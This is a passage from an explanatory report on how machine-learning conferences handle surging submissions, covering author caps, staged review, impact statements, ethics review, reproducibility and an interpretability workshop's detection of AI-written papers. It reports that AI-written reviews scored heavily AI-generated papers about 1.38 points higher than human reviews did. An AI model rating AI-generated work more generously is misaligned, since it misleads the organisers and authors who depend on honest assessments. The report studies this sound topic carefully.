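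The restriction on researchers from other fields matters most for safety research. ICLR's list of qualifying venues includes no conferences in computer security, law or the social sciences. A team of security specialists who test models for dangerous abilities could submit only one paper unless they found a co-author with a publication in machine learning. The limit would not affect safety researchers who already work with someone from machine learning.

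### When co-authors lose their papers

A per-author limit can also make people lose more papers than they had over the limit. Suppose three newcomers, Ana, Ben and Chen, write three papers in pairs. Each is on two papers, one more than ICLR allows. Only one of the three papers can stay, because any two share an author. If Ana and Ben's paper stays, Chen loses two papers despite being only one over the limit. Cao and colleagues prove that, with three or more authors, some cases have no solution in which everyone loses only their excess papers.

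Random rejection is hardest on people with only one paper. If a professor has 21 papers at ICLR, the organisers must reject one of them. The professor loses about 5% of their submissions, but a student on that paper may have nothing else under review. Cao and colleagues propose choosing which papers to reject based on the share of each author's submissions that would be lost, which would protect the student. ICLR's early warning lets the professor choose a paper to withdraw instead, but the professor could still choose the student's.

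### ICLR and arXiv after the limits

Submissions to ICLR 2027 roughly doubled despite the limits, to more than 40,000 valid papers by NetEase's count. This does not show that the limits failed, because even a limit that worked as intended would have had a small effect compared with this growth. If the newcomer limit blocked 4% of papers, as the 2026 figures suggest, authors would have submitted about 41,700 without it.

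ICLR's choice of deadline may have mattered more than the newcomer limit. Its guidelines originally asked for full papers by 16 September, eight days before NeurIPS announced its decisions. ICLR bars papers that are under review elsewhere, so moving the deadline to 25 September opened the conference to about 22,800 papers that NeurIPS had just rejected. If just a fifth of them went to ICLR, they would have added about 4,600 submissions, almost three times as many as the newcomer limit probably removed. Many would otherwise have gone to a later conference, so the new date may have shifted reviewing work between conferences more than it added to the total.

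The organisers also faced complaints about papers they rejected without review. Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026) reports that critics accused leading conferences of taking a "guillotine" to research. ICLR replied that it had to cull some papers after an influx of poorly written AI-generated work. ICLR had promised to reject excess papers at random, and critics can fairly call that arbitrary. Rejecting a paper for poor writing requires judgment, and its fairness depends on who looked at the paper and whether its authors could appeal.

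ICLR introduced the limits partly to protect reviewers' attention, so the quality of its first reviews matters too. Jiqizhixin's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026) collects complaints that authors posted in early November. One reviewer asked for an explanation of standard deviation. Another paper received two almost identical comments and a third that began with a chatbot's stock opening. The researcher Jiaxin Pei complained that AI reviewers can list a hundred limitations of any paper without recognising which would undermine its main result.

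A handful of bad reviews is weak evidence about the average, because people tend to post the strangest reviews they receive and 40,000 papers would need about 160,000 reviews at the previous year's rate. ICLR had tried to prevent some of these problems by requiring reviewers who use AI to submit their own initial assessment and a full record of their exchanges with the model.

Better evidence about the limits should arrive after ICLR announces its decisions, which Jiqizhixin expects on 16 December. ICLR will then reveal who wrote each submission, including the rejected ones. If many authors have exactly 20 papers, the cap probably stopped some of them from submitting more. If a researcher is the only qualified author on a dozen unrelated papers by newcomers, gift authorship is a likely explanation.

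arXiv's limit has been in force only briefly. Gault (2026) reports that moderators were struggling to keep up when arXiv introduced it. Monthly submissions had doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, the first month under the limit.

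October's total was 4% higher than September's. Doubling in two years requires growth of about 3% a month, so there is no sign of a slowdown. But ICLR's deadline fell in late September, and many of its authors may have posted their papers in October. A more informative comparison would be between the number of people who submitted three or more papers in September and the number of their co-authors who began submitting in October. If the same groups took turns submitting, arXiv would need to count papers by author instead of by submitter. The limit could also help without reducing the total, if moderators had fewer problem papers to deal with.

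### What stricter limits would achieve

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated several limits using the noise model they had fitted to the NeurIPS experiments. They gave the simulated authors different levels of ability and ran the conference for three cycles so that some could earn an acceptance. They tested a limit of two papers per lead author instead of the cap of 20, which affects almost no one.

| Limit | Papers submitted | Expert hours per paper written | Share of the top 3% of papers accepted | Share of blocked papers led by the newest authors |
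|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.0 | 91% | |
| ICLR's newcomer limit | 96.4% | 5.8 | 89% | 76% |
| A past acceptance required | 90.2% | 5.4 | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 75.6% | 4.5 | 89% | 29% |

ICLR's newcomer limit blocks 3.6% of papers in the simulation, close to the 4% suggested by ICLR's own figures. Authors who had just entered the field make up 29% of the simulated authors but lead 76% of the blocked papers. The limit does not improve the selection, because a past acceptance depends so much on chance that authors who have one are only slightly more able than the rest.

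The simulation probably makes the newcomer limit look worse than it is, because it assumes that newcomers are as able as everyone else. ICLR accepted 15% of papers with no committee member among their authors, compared with the usual 31%. In the same noise model, this difference implies that those papers are worse by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. The blocked papers would then be weaker than Arbuzov and colleagues assume, though blocking them would still save only about 4% of reviewers' time.

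A limit of two papers saves 24% of the hours. Authors submit their better papers, but about 6% of the top 3% are still left out. Arbuzov and colleagues count this heavily against the limit. Yet the share of top papers accepted falls by only two percentage points, since reviewers would have rejected some of the missing papers anyway. At the size of NeurIPS 2026, the conference would lose roughly 20 of its 900 best papers and save about 44,000 hours, or 22 years of one person's work. Many organisers might reasonably accept that trade-off, especially since authors could still post the missing papers as preprints.

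This result depends on authors knowing which of their papers are best. The simulation assumes an error variance of 1 for an author's rating of a paper and 2.45 for a reviewer's. Two co-authors whose ratings each had an error variance of 1 would disagree about which of two papers was better a third of the time, which matches the 2021 NeurIPS survey. The assumption therefore looks reasonable, as long as co-authors don't misjudge their papers in the same way. A bigger weakness is that groups could avoid the limit by changing who is listed first.

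### Reading every paper a little

Arbuzov and colleagues propose staged review instead of limits. It puts 1,000 submissions through four steps:

1. An AI system reads each paper for clarity and basic errors of reasoning, and returns about 200 to their authors.
2. The system drafts a summary of each remaining paper, covering the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence. The authors correct it. Each submission also names one author as a reader, who sorts sets of ten summaries from best to worst. Twenty readers see each summary, which takes 1,600 hours in total.
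3. The 300 highest-ranked papers get three full reviews each, for another 1,800 hours. These reviewers check whether the paper supports its summary, and a confirmed flaw removes it.
4. The organisers combine the sorting with the reviews and accept 245 papers.

Besides saving time, staged review selects better papers in the simulation, because many rough judgments can be more accurate than a few careful ones. In the noise model, the average of three reviews has a correlation of 0.74 with a paper's quality, while the average of twenty equally noisy judgments reaches 0.94. Staged review accepts 99% of the top 3% of papers, compared with 91% under the current process.

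Nobody has measured three of the assumptions behind these figures: how accurately people can rank papers from summaries, whether readers drawn from the submitting authors judge as well as today's reviewers, and how reliable the AI check is. The simulation assumes each kind of judgment has the same error as a full review. Arbuzov and colleagues also tested less favourable assumptions on papers that belong in the top 10% but not the top 3%. Conferences now accept 74% of these papers, and staged review accepts 95.5%. Staged review's acceptance rate falls to 86% if sorting summaries is three times as noisy as a full review, and to today's 74% only if all the readers are six times as noisy as today's reviewers.

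Errors that readers share are more worrying. If a summary omits a weakness, all twenty readers may miss it. When Arbuzov and colleagues assumed that part of the error was common to all readers, the acceptance rate for the same papers fell to 81.5%. That is still better than today, but they had to guess how errors would overlap among readers who see only a summary.

Astronomers who apply for time at the ALMA observatory already rank one another's proposals, ten at a time. Across five rounds with more than 8,000 applications, the results showed much the same patterns as those of expert panels. This is encouraging, but the astronomers read short proposals in full, whereas conference readers would have to judge long papers from summaries that the authors had approved. Readers' own papers would also be competing with the ones they ranked, so they could rank rivals unfairly low. Giving each reader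 a random set of papers makes this harder to organise, and the conference could prevent it by having people rank only papers outside their own group.

The ICLR chairs disagree with Arbuzov and colleagues about whether newcomers can judge papers. The chairs limit newcomers' papers partly because people early in their careers may miss common mistakes. In Arbuzov and colleagues' staged review, newcomers serve as readers on the same terms as everyone else. A conference could settle much of this disagreement by asking newcomers and experienced reviewers to rank the same summaries, then comparing both rankings with full reviews of the papers.

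Staged review would save time, but it poses a particular problem for safety research because 70% of papers would get no full review from a human. Researchers could still post a flawed safety test as a preprint, and outsiders would have no expert criticism to consult. ICLR now publishes the reviews of rejected papers, so a company or regulator can at least see what reviewers objected to. Careful replications might also do badly in the sorting. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that sorting may favour work that is easy to summarise and hard to dispute, but their simulation cannot test whether it does.

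Hiemstra wants conferences to stop taking submissions and invite their speakers instead, hoping that women and researchers from low-income countries would be better represented. That would remove most of the reviewing, but a few organisers would decide who got the career benefits of a conference paper.

### Flooding a conference on purpose

Limits may be more useful against deliberate abuse than against ordinary growth. Shan and colleagues warn, for example, that someone could submit worthless papers to create places for good ones. At a very large conference, they would gain little by doing this. Suppose a group with 20 genuine papers at NeurIPS 2026 had also submitted 3,000 fake ones. The fakes would have created about 750 places and raised the acceptance rate of genuine papers from 25% to 27.4%. But the extra places would have benefited every author, so the group could have expected only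 half an extra acceptance.

Small venues are easier targets. At a workshop with 200 genuine submissions, adding 100 fake papers would raise the acceptance rate of genuine papers from 25% to 37.5%. A group with four genuine papers would gain the same half an acceptance on average, with a thirtieth as many fakes. Organisers can remove this incentive by fixing the number of places in advance or by calculating the acceptance rate after desk rejections.

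Neither measure would stop someone who only wanted to overwhelm the reviewers. At three reviews per paper and two hours per review, 3,000 fake papers would waste 18,000 hours if nobody caught them. Without limits, one person could submit them all. Under ICLR's rules, that person would need either 3,000 newcomer accounts or 150 qualified accomplices with 20 papers each, and a new account without an institutional email address can take two weeks to get through moderation. The simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues leaves out this protection because it contains no low-effort submissions. Almost no honest author reaches a cap of 20 papers, so the cap is easier to defend as a safeguard against such attacks than as a way to save reviewers' time.

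## Rules meant to change norms: impact statements and reproducibility checks at NeurIPS

Submission limits affect how many papers researchers submit. NeurIPS has also tried to change researchers' habits. In 2019 it asked them to share their code, and in 2020 it asked them to write about the harm their work might do. Both attempts came before the present surge in submissions. They are the best-documented evidence on whether a conference can change a field's norms, the shared expectations about what a good researcher does.

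### Why NeurIPS asked for impact statements

For its 2020 meeting, NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact section covering possible benefits and harms to society. The program chairs thought machine learning had come to affect so many people that researchers should consider misuse and failure along with useful applications. Reviewers checked whether the statement was adequate, but the conference would not reject a paper for its statement alone. Researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that the section did not apply.

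Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) argue for the rule in detail in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. Researchers know the weaknesses of their own methods, so they can often see a risk before anyone else. An early warning gives lawmakers time to prepare and other researchers time to look for a fix. Writing the statement might also lead authors to choose different projects. And a conference that collects thousands of statements can see which risks researchers agree on and which they dispute.

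Prunkl and colleagues had serious doubts that the rule would work. NeurIPS asked about harm after the experiments were finished, whereas university ethics boards and some funders judge a project before it starts. An earlier British trial was also discouraging. Nanoscientists applying for grants had to list the risks of their work, including risks to society, and most listed minor ones such as laboratory safety. None discussed future effects on society, and some later said they had felt unqualified for the task. Prunkl and colleagues expected boilerplate if the instructions were strict and poor statements if they were loose. They also thought that authors short of time would work on the paper instead, and that company researchers might play down risks that could embarrass their employers.

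### What authors wrote

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. About 10% of papers opted out, for example by stating that the section did not apply. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Half of the statements had 138 words or fewer. A short statement can be adequate, since a proof about how fast an algorithm converges may have no foreseeable social effects.

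The longest statement, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors worked mainly on that analysis. Few university groups could spare anyone for such work.

Authors wrote more about benefits than about harm. On average, a statement contained 4.6 words from a list of synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 from a list for "negative". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, because an author who mentions healthcare may imply a benefit without using the listed words. But the result fits what Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues found in a close reading of 300 statements. In that sample, some authors left out negative effects, mentioned them only briefly or stated that there were none. The most common topics were bias (24% of statements), reliability (21%)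 and privacy (19%).

The 1,898 impact statements probably contain little about severe risks from AI. The word "safety" appears in them 202 times, so at most 11% of the statements contain it, and some of those presumably refer to the safety of cars or robots.

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a survey of 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted to NeurIPS. Most of the 37 had spent less than two hours on their impact statement, and more than three quarters believed it played no part in the decision on their paper. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think about the effects of their work. The survey was shared through mailing lists, chat groups and social media, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

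The survey also shows why boilerplate is hard to prevent. When asked what would have helped them most, 92% of respondents wanted examples of statements. But one respondent expected authors to take their "inspiration" from previous years' papers once there were enough. Examples that help conscientious authors would also give others something to copy.

These studies are good evidence that many statements were thin. They cannot show whether writing a statement changed anybody's later research, which may be the most valuable effect Prunkl and colleagues hoped for. Finding out would require following the same authors for several years, and NeurIPS dropped the separate section after one year.

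*Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explains that authors had asked for more guidance and more freedom in discussing impact. The 2021 program chairs therefore moved impact to a checklist, which asked authors whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society. Authors could answer "no" without risking rejection. Any discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. As Ashurst and colleagues point out, authors could use the ninth page for anything they liked. Many would have had good reason to use it for another experiment, since reviewers were more likely to ask for one.

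### Ethics review

NeurIPS also introduced ethics review in 2020. Reviewers could flag a paper, and if its technical reviews were strong, specialists in ethics and AI policy assessed it. They assessed 13 papers, according to the program chairs' account quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). NeurIPS rejected four of them on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as removing a problematic dataset. The blog's author objected that outsiders could not tell what criteria the conference had used. The four rejected papers might have broken professional rules, or reviewers might simply have disliked their research questions.

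In 2021, NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers to assess flagged papers regardless of their scientific merit. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". Reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions. The chairs rejected one paper on ethical grounds and conditionally accepted eight, all of which were eventually accepted.

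The flags were unreliable. When two ethics reviewers assessed a paper, both reported no ethical issue in about 35% of cases and they disagreed in another 26%. Some reviewers had flagged papers for badly presented results. The chairs also searched for keywords, including the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn, and found papers that reviewers should have flagged.

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, tested whether authors change their research after a reviewer flags it. They studied ICLR, which publishes rejected papers along with their reviews. Between 2022 and 2026, ICLR reviewers flagged 2,498 papers, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues found later public versions of 446 of these and compared the parts the reviewer had objected to.

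- In 217 papers (49%), the authors had changed nothing related to the concern.
- In 153 (34%), they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding to the limitations.
- In 76 (17%), they had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing information that identified people or adding a safety test.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. This carried little risk at the next conference, because a second set of reviewers seldom flags the same papers, as the two-committee experiment of 2021 showed. NeurIPS now also tells reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews, because those reviews could reveal who wrote it.

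The result probably understates how effective ethics review is. If a third of ICLR's flags were groundless, as the NeurIPS figures suggest, authors had no reason to act on them. The 76 papers with real changes would then be about 26% of the papers with a genuine problem. Nishi and colleagues also could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. But some of the 76 might have changed anyway, and there is no comparison with unflagged papers.

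Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference about earlier flags, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check what happened. A conference could verify these disclosures for papers previously submitted to ICLR, but it would have to trust authors about NeurIPS and ICML, which publish a rejected paper only if its authors agree.

### The reproducibility programme

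A result is reproducible if someone else can get it again from the same data and code. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) cite an attempt to replicate 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5%. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. The gap suggests that many papers left out something essential, though authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help.

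The NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility programme had three parts. Under a code policy, the organisers expected researchers whose accepted papers presented a new algorithm to release their code by the time they submitted the final version. The organisers also asked all authors to complete a checklist on how they had run and reported their experiments, and invited people to try to repeat the results of accepted papers in a reproduction challenge.

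| Conference | Policy on code | Submissions with code | Accepted papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may include it | | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Strongly encouraged, and considered in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

The share of accepted papers with code rose by at least 24 percentage points in a year. The policy may have caused some of this, but sharing code was becoming more common anyway. ICML had already reached 67% by the middle of 2019, a few months before authors sent NeurIPS their final versions. ICML had its own code policy, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of such policies from the general trend. The checklist and the challenge also began at NeurIPS at about the same time, and either could have encouraged authors to share code.

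The rise from 40% to 74.4% within 2019 is harder to interpret, because the first figure covers all submissions and the second only accepted papers. Papers with code got higher scores, so they were probably more likely to be accepted. If NeurIPS accepted 26% of them, compared with 21.1% of all papers, then 49% of accepted papers would have had code at submission, and authors would have added it to another 25% afterwards. The 40% is also based on what authors reported, and reviewers confirmed the code for only 71.5% of those papers.

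In the survey, reviewers said in 5,298 answers that a paper came with code. They had looked at the code in 2,255 of these cases and found it helpful in 1,315, about a quarter of the total. Many more people might use the code after publication, but Pineau and colleagues did not measure that. They acknowledge having no conclusive evidence that the programme made papers better.

The reproduction challenge tested results directly. Participants signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted. Of their reports, 84 went through review, and a journal published the best ones. Many participants were students whose professors had made the challenge a final course project. This is a promising way around the incentives that discourage replication, because the students earned a grade for checking someone else's work and a few also got a publication.

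### Can checking explain the difference?

The code policy has a better record than the impact statement, possibly because others can check whether authors complied. Readers can see at once whether a paper links to code, but they cannot tell from a paragraph about privacy how long its author thought about the subject.

Compliance rates alone do not support this explanation. About 90% of accepted papers in 2020 had an impact statement, compared with the 74.4% that had code in 2019, but NeurIPS required the statement and only expected the code. The code policy looks more successful because a link to working code has some value even if the author provided it reluctantly, whereas an impact statement written without thought has almost no value.

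The reproducibility checklist allows a fairer comparison, because the same authors filled it in for the same conference. Like the impact statement, it relied on authors to judge their own work. They claimed a clear mathematical description in 97% of papers. In 36%, they marked error bars, which show how uncertain a result is, as not applicable. Only 9% of submissions had theory as their main subject, so many of the 36% probably reported experiments for which error bars would have made sense. Only a third of reviewers found the answers useful. These results fit the idea that a conference gets more from asking for something others can check than from asking authors to judge their own work.

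Checking is not enough on its own, however, as the ethics reviews show.

| What reviewers or organisers asked for | Could others check it? | What authors stood to gain or lose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impact statement (NeurIPS 2020) | Only that it existed | Very little | 90% wrote one, usually short |
| Code (NeurIPS 2019) | Yes | Users, and perhaps a higher score | 74.4% of accepted papers had it |
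| Changes as a condition of acceptance (NeurIPS 2021) | Yes | The paper's acceptance | All eight papers got in |
| Changes after an ethics flag and a rejection (ICLR) | Often | Very little | 17% changed methods or procedures |

Anyone could check whether a rejected ICLR paper still contained personal data, but few authors made changes such as removing it once acceptance was no longer at stake. Eight conditional acceptances are a small sample, and the chairs had already rejected the one paper whose problems they thought could not be fixed in time. Still, the pattern suggests that authors act on a request when they gain something by it and others can check the result. Sharing code meets both conditions without much enforcement. A frank account of how one's work could hurt people meets neither, and it might also worry an employer.

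### What remains in the 2026 rules

NeurIPS still requires the checklist and encourages authors to release code. It no longer requires a section on broader impact, although authors should consider possible harm and may discuss it anywhere within the page limit. The published paper now includes the completed checklist, which authors could leave out in 2021. This is an improvement because readers can compare the answers with the paper. EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, began publishing its checklists in 2025, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

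Ethics review has become stricter, at least in its written rules. Reviewers now flag a paper only if the concern would justify rejection once confirmed. The handbook's example is a paper that fails to discuss how others could misuse its method. An area chair can ask for a revision or reject the paper, so leaving out this discussion can now lead to rejection. That gives authors a reason to include one, though the discussion may still be poor.

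NeurIPS also introduced contribution types in 2026, hoping to attract a wider range of papers. As NeurIPS (2026) announced in April, authors choose one of five:

- General, for most papers.
- Theory, for proofs and other theoretical analysis.
- Use-Inspired, for work on a specific practical need.
- Concept & Feasibility, for a very original idea that one paper cannot fully test.
- Negative Results, for work that explains why something failed.

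Reviewers interpret quality, clarity, significance and originality differently for each type of paper. This is an attempt to change what reviewers value, and it could help some safety research. A paper showing that a popular safety method does not work, and why, now has its own category, though NeurIPS warns that the standard for negative results is high. Replications of safety tests still have no category, so researchers would presumably submit them as General, where they would face the usual demand for new findings. Acceptance rates by type would show whether the new categories help.

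ICML also asks reviewers about a paper's societal impact in its 2026 review form, which Dudík reproduces. The changes Agarwal and colleagues announced for that year mainly address the number of papers and abuse of the review process. For example, authors who submit several related papers must cite and discuss each one in the others, which discourages splitting one result into many papers.

None of these rules deals specifically with severe risks from AI, though the NeurIPS code of ethics comes closest. Under the code, authors should consider whether someone could use their technology to injure or kill people, and should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. This would cover a model that helped people make biological weapons. But the code sets no threshold for a dangerous ability, requires no test for one, and does not mention AI systems that might escape human control.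 The ethics reviewers have also specialized in other areas. In 2021, 92 of the 105 listed bias and fairness as an area of expertise, and the form had no category for catastrophic accidents.

The rules on disclosure may affect safety researchers more than other authors. People who discover how to break a deployed system's safeguards should follow its owner's disclosure procedures, and Bengio and colleagues list failure to do so among the common problems of 2021. Following the procedures can delay a safety paper, but it gives the owner time to fix the flaw.

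A conference that wanted to address severe risks could borrow from the code policy and ask for something reviewers can check. As a condition of acceptance, it could require authors who release a powerful model to name the tests they ran for dangerous abilities and link to the results. The value of this rule would depend on the quality of the tests. The check would also often come after the model was public, because many authors release a model with the preprint, months before any decision. A company that disliked the rule could release its model without submitting a paper, so the rule would mostly affect university groups, whose models are rarely the most powerful.

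## Safety research at the conferences: an interpretability workshop and safety benchmarks

Conference organisers rarely publish results by subject, so it is hard to tell how their rules and workloads affect safety papers. This section looks more closely at two groups of papers. The first is the submissions to an interpretability workshop, whose organisers measured how much of the text AI had written. The second is papers on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare language models, including on safety.

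### How much safety research there is

Estimates of the amount of safety research depend on what counts as safety. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six large machine learning and language processing conferences, going back to 2018 for three and 2020 for the rest. They found 445 papers up to 2024 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. Of these, 8.1%, or about 36, measured alignment, a category that includes tests of whether a model is harmless. This count excludes safety papers that didn't introduce or substantially change a benchmark, and tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking might fall into a different category.

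A second count comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which received 801 submissions in 2026, about 3% of the number sent to the main ICML conference that year. Defining safety research by the workshop's subject is too broad, because some people study the inside of a model out of curiosity or to make it more efficient, and also too narrow, because it leaves out alignment and safety testing.

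Neither figure gives the share of all conference papers that are about safety. Someone could estimate it by classifying a random sample of ICLR submissions, since ICLR makes rejected papers public too. If 5% of a sample of 1,000 papers were about safety, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a trained model to work out the steps it takes to produce an answer. If they succeeded, developers could look inside a model for signs of deception or dangerous knowledge instead of judging it only by its answers.

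The workshop is a one-subject meeting that has taken place three times alongside a large conference, with its own organisers and reviewers.

| | ICML 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions, including desk-rejected papers | 143 | 320 | 801 |
| Share with a single author | 9% | | 24% |
| Share whose first author was also first author of another submission | 6% | | 19% |

Submissions to the interpretability workshop grew from 143 to 320 in 17 months, doubling about every 15 months. They then grew to 801 in seven months, doubling about every five. Two more doublings would give the workshop more submissions than the whole 2026 Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), which received 2,939 and accepted 856, according to Klinger (2026), in *Conference Report*.

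AI tools probably explain part of this. A coding agent can now run experiments and write them up, so one person can produce what used to take a small team. Single-author papers at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* also rose 13-fold in one year. At ICLR 2026, 15% of the papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors had a single author. The workshop's share of single-author papers was higher, even though it covers all submissions, not just those without a qualified reviewer.

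But single-author papers account for only about a quarter of the workshop's growth. They rose from about 13 to 192, while papers with several authors more than quadrupled, from about 130 to 609. Interpretability is a young subject that is attracting new people. Some of the larger teams also used AI, and the organisers did not try to separate the causes of the growth.

Finding reviewers for this work is harder than the size of the field suggests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has more than twenty authors, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT, Harvard and elsewhere. NeurIPS treats recent co-authorship as a conflict of interest, so if this paper counts, none of its authors could review another's submission to NeurIPS 2026.

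### How the organisers dealt with AI-written papers

The workshop's program chairs read hundreds of abstracts. Although they are specialists in the subject, they often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. Before review began, they ran all 801 submissions through Pangram's AI-text detector, to flag abstracts that seemed heavily AI-generated, and through an automatic check for invented references. One of the chairs then read each flagged paper.

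The workshop's chairs desk-rejected 59 papers, or 7% of submissions, for incomprehensible abstracts or egregiously invented references. Their rule was milder than that of the NeurIPS position paper track, which rejected 18.4% of submissions for AI-written text. The chairs accept AI assistance in research and writing, but ask that authors know what is in their paper and be able to defend it.

Even so, many poor papers reached the reviewers, who complained about the time they spent on them. The chairs ran the detector on every submission and review to find out how common AI-written text was. A paper's score was the share of its passages that the detector flagged, as in the NeurIPS position track.

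Rejected and desk-rejected papers had the most flagged text. The amount fell steadily as outcomes improved and was lowest among the spotlights, the papers the workshop chose as its best. More than 90% of the spotlight papers had under a quarter of their passages flagged.

The chairs used the detector to decide which abstracts to examine for desk rejection, which explains part of this pattern but not why spotlights had less AI text than ordinary accepted papers. The most likely explanation for that difference is that reviewers and area chairs could still recognise good work among so many submissions, at least when choosing the best papers.

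A less flattering explanation is that reviewers dislike the style of AI text and mark papers down for it. The detector cannot settle this, because it also relies on style. The organisers could test this explanation by having people rewrite a few dozen rejected papers without changing the research, then sending both versions to new reviewers. If the rewritten versions scored much higher, the reviewers would have been responding partly to style.

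The detector seldom mistakes human writing for AI text, so false alarms probably did not create the pattern. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, a post on a statistics blog, disputes the charge that the software discriminates against people who write in a second language, citing large audits that found no difference in error rates for this group. It also reports that a bounty programme had produced only one false alarm on a long text from before 2020, a poem that repeats the same six words four thousand times. The bounty claim comes from Pangram's chief executive, who also gave the workshop free use of the software.

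### AI reviews of AI papers

The detector classified nearly all reviews for the 2024 workshop as human-written. By 2026, it flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews and the whole text of 17%. These figures are rough because a review is usually only a few passages long, so one borderline passage can change its score a lot.

AI-written reviews rated AI-written papers higher than human-written reviews did. Among papers and reviews that the detector classified with confidence, heavily AI-generated papers got an average recommendation of 3.82 from AI-written reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones. The chairs then looked at 24 heavily AI-generated papers with at least one review of each kind. On these papers, the AI-written reviews' scores were 1.38 points higher on average, and all four of their detailed ratings were also higher.

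The sample is only 24 papers, but the gap is large. If the difference between the two kinds of review had a standard deviation of 1.5 points from paper to paper, the margin of error would be about 0.6 points either way. The gap would still be clearly above zero, though its exact size is much less certain.

Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that AI-written reviews went to better papers, but the reviewers may still differ. A reviewer who has a language model write the review may be in a hurry, and so may give a generous score to avoid an argument with the authors. The gap in scores might then have little to do with how the model rates papers.

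The workshop's result and ICML's randomised experiment can both be right, although they seem to conflict. In ICML's experiment, AI text changed a review's score by at most about a quarter of a point, but that figure is an average over all kinds of papers, while the 24 workshop papers were all heavily AI-generated. A model that scores polished but empty papers too highly could have almost no effect on the average at a conference where most papers are not like that. ICML could check this by repeating its comparison for the papers with the most AI text.

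If such a bias exists, it could affect many papers. If each paper gets three reviews and 17% of all reviews are entirely AI-written and randomly distributed, then 43% of papers get at least one AI-written review (1 − 0.83³). For a heavily AI-generated paper, replacing one human review with an AI-written one would raise the average score by 1.38/3, or about 0.46 points. That could be enough to get a borderline paper accepted.

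At the workshop, accepting a paper by mistake was less likely to keep another one out. The venue had room for roughly 200 posters, but the chairs accepted every paper that area chairs thought good enough and made the overflow virtual posters. This was fairer to authors than rejecting good papers for lack of space, but it also meant that only the judgment of reviewers and area chairs limited how many people could list an acceptance on their CV.

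### Names, reputations and poor taste

The chairs asked for permission to publish some heavily AI-generated abstracts as examples, and nearly all the authors declined. If people are embarrassed to be associated with such work, publicity might deter them from submitting it. The chairs therefore suggest that conferences publish authors' names for rejected papers as well as accepted ones, perhaps with detector scores and warnings about invented references. Anyone who repeatedly submitted careless papers would become publicly known for it.

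ICLR already publishes every paper's author names once review is over. The ICLR chairs think this is especially valuable now, because people who ask for a reviewer's time should be willing to stand behind their paper. But ICLR has done this since it began open reviewing, and its submissions have still roughly doubled for 2027, so naming authors evidently doesn't prevent a surge, though it may improve some papers. A student applying for a first research post has little reputation to lose, and may expect that nobody will look up a rejected paper. Publishing detector scores would add a new risk, because readers might mistake a measure of style for a finding of misconduct.

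Another suggestion is to create separate venues that welcome AI-assisted safety research, so that authors could share useful results without adding to the main workshop's submissions. The new venues would still need reviewers, however, and these would probably be the same specialists.

Organisers of other conferences have also noticed problems in interpretability. The ICLR chairs write that AI systems seem to have poor taste in research questions even when their results are correct. They cite a post by the COLM chairs about "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability", from "slop", slang for careless AI-generated material. Theory and interpretability may be especially prone to slop because people can do both with little computing power. An explanation of what one part of a small model does is also easy to propose and slow to disprove.

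Specialised reviewing can still keep much of this out. Klinger, a professor of language processing who attended COLM in October 2026, noticed only one accepted paper that made him wonder how it had passed review. This is one visitor's impression, and he says he knows less about language models than about the topics at his usual conferences. But it fits the evidence from the workshop's spotlights that the best-regarded papers are mostly still sound and that the worst harm so far is the loss of reviewers' time.

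### Whether a benchmark measures what it claims

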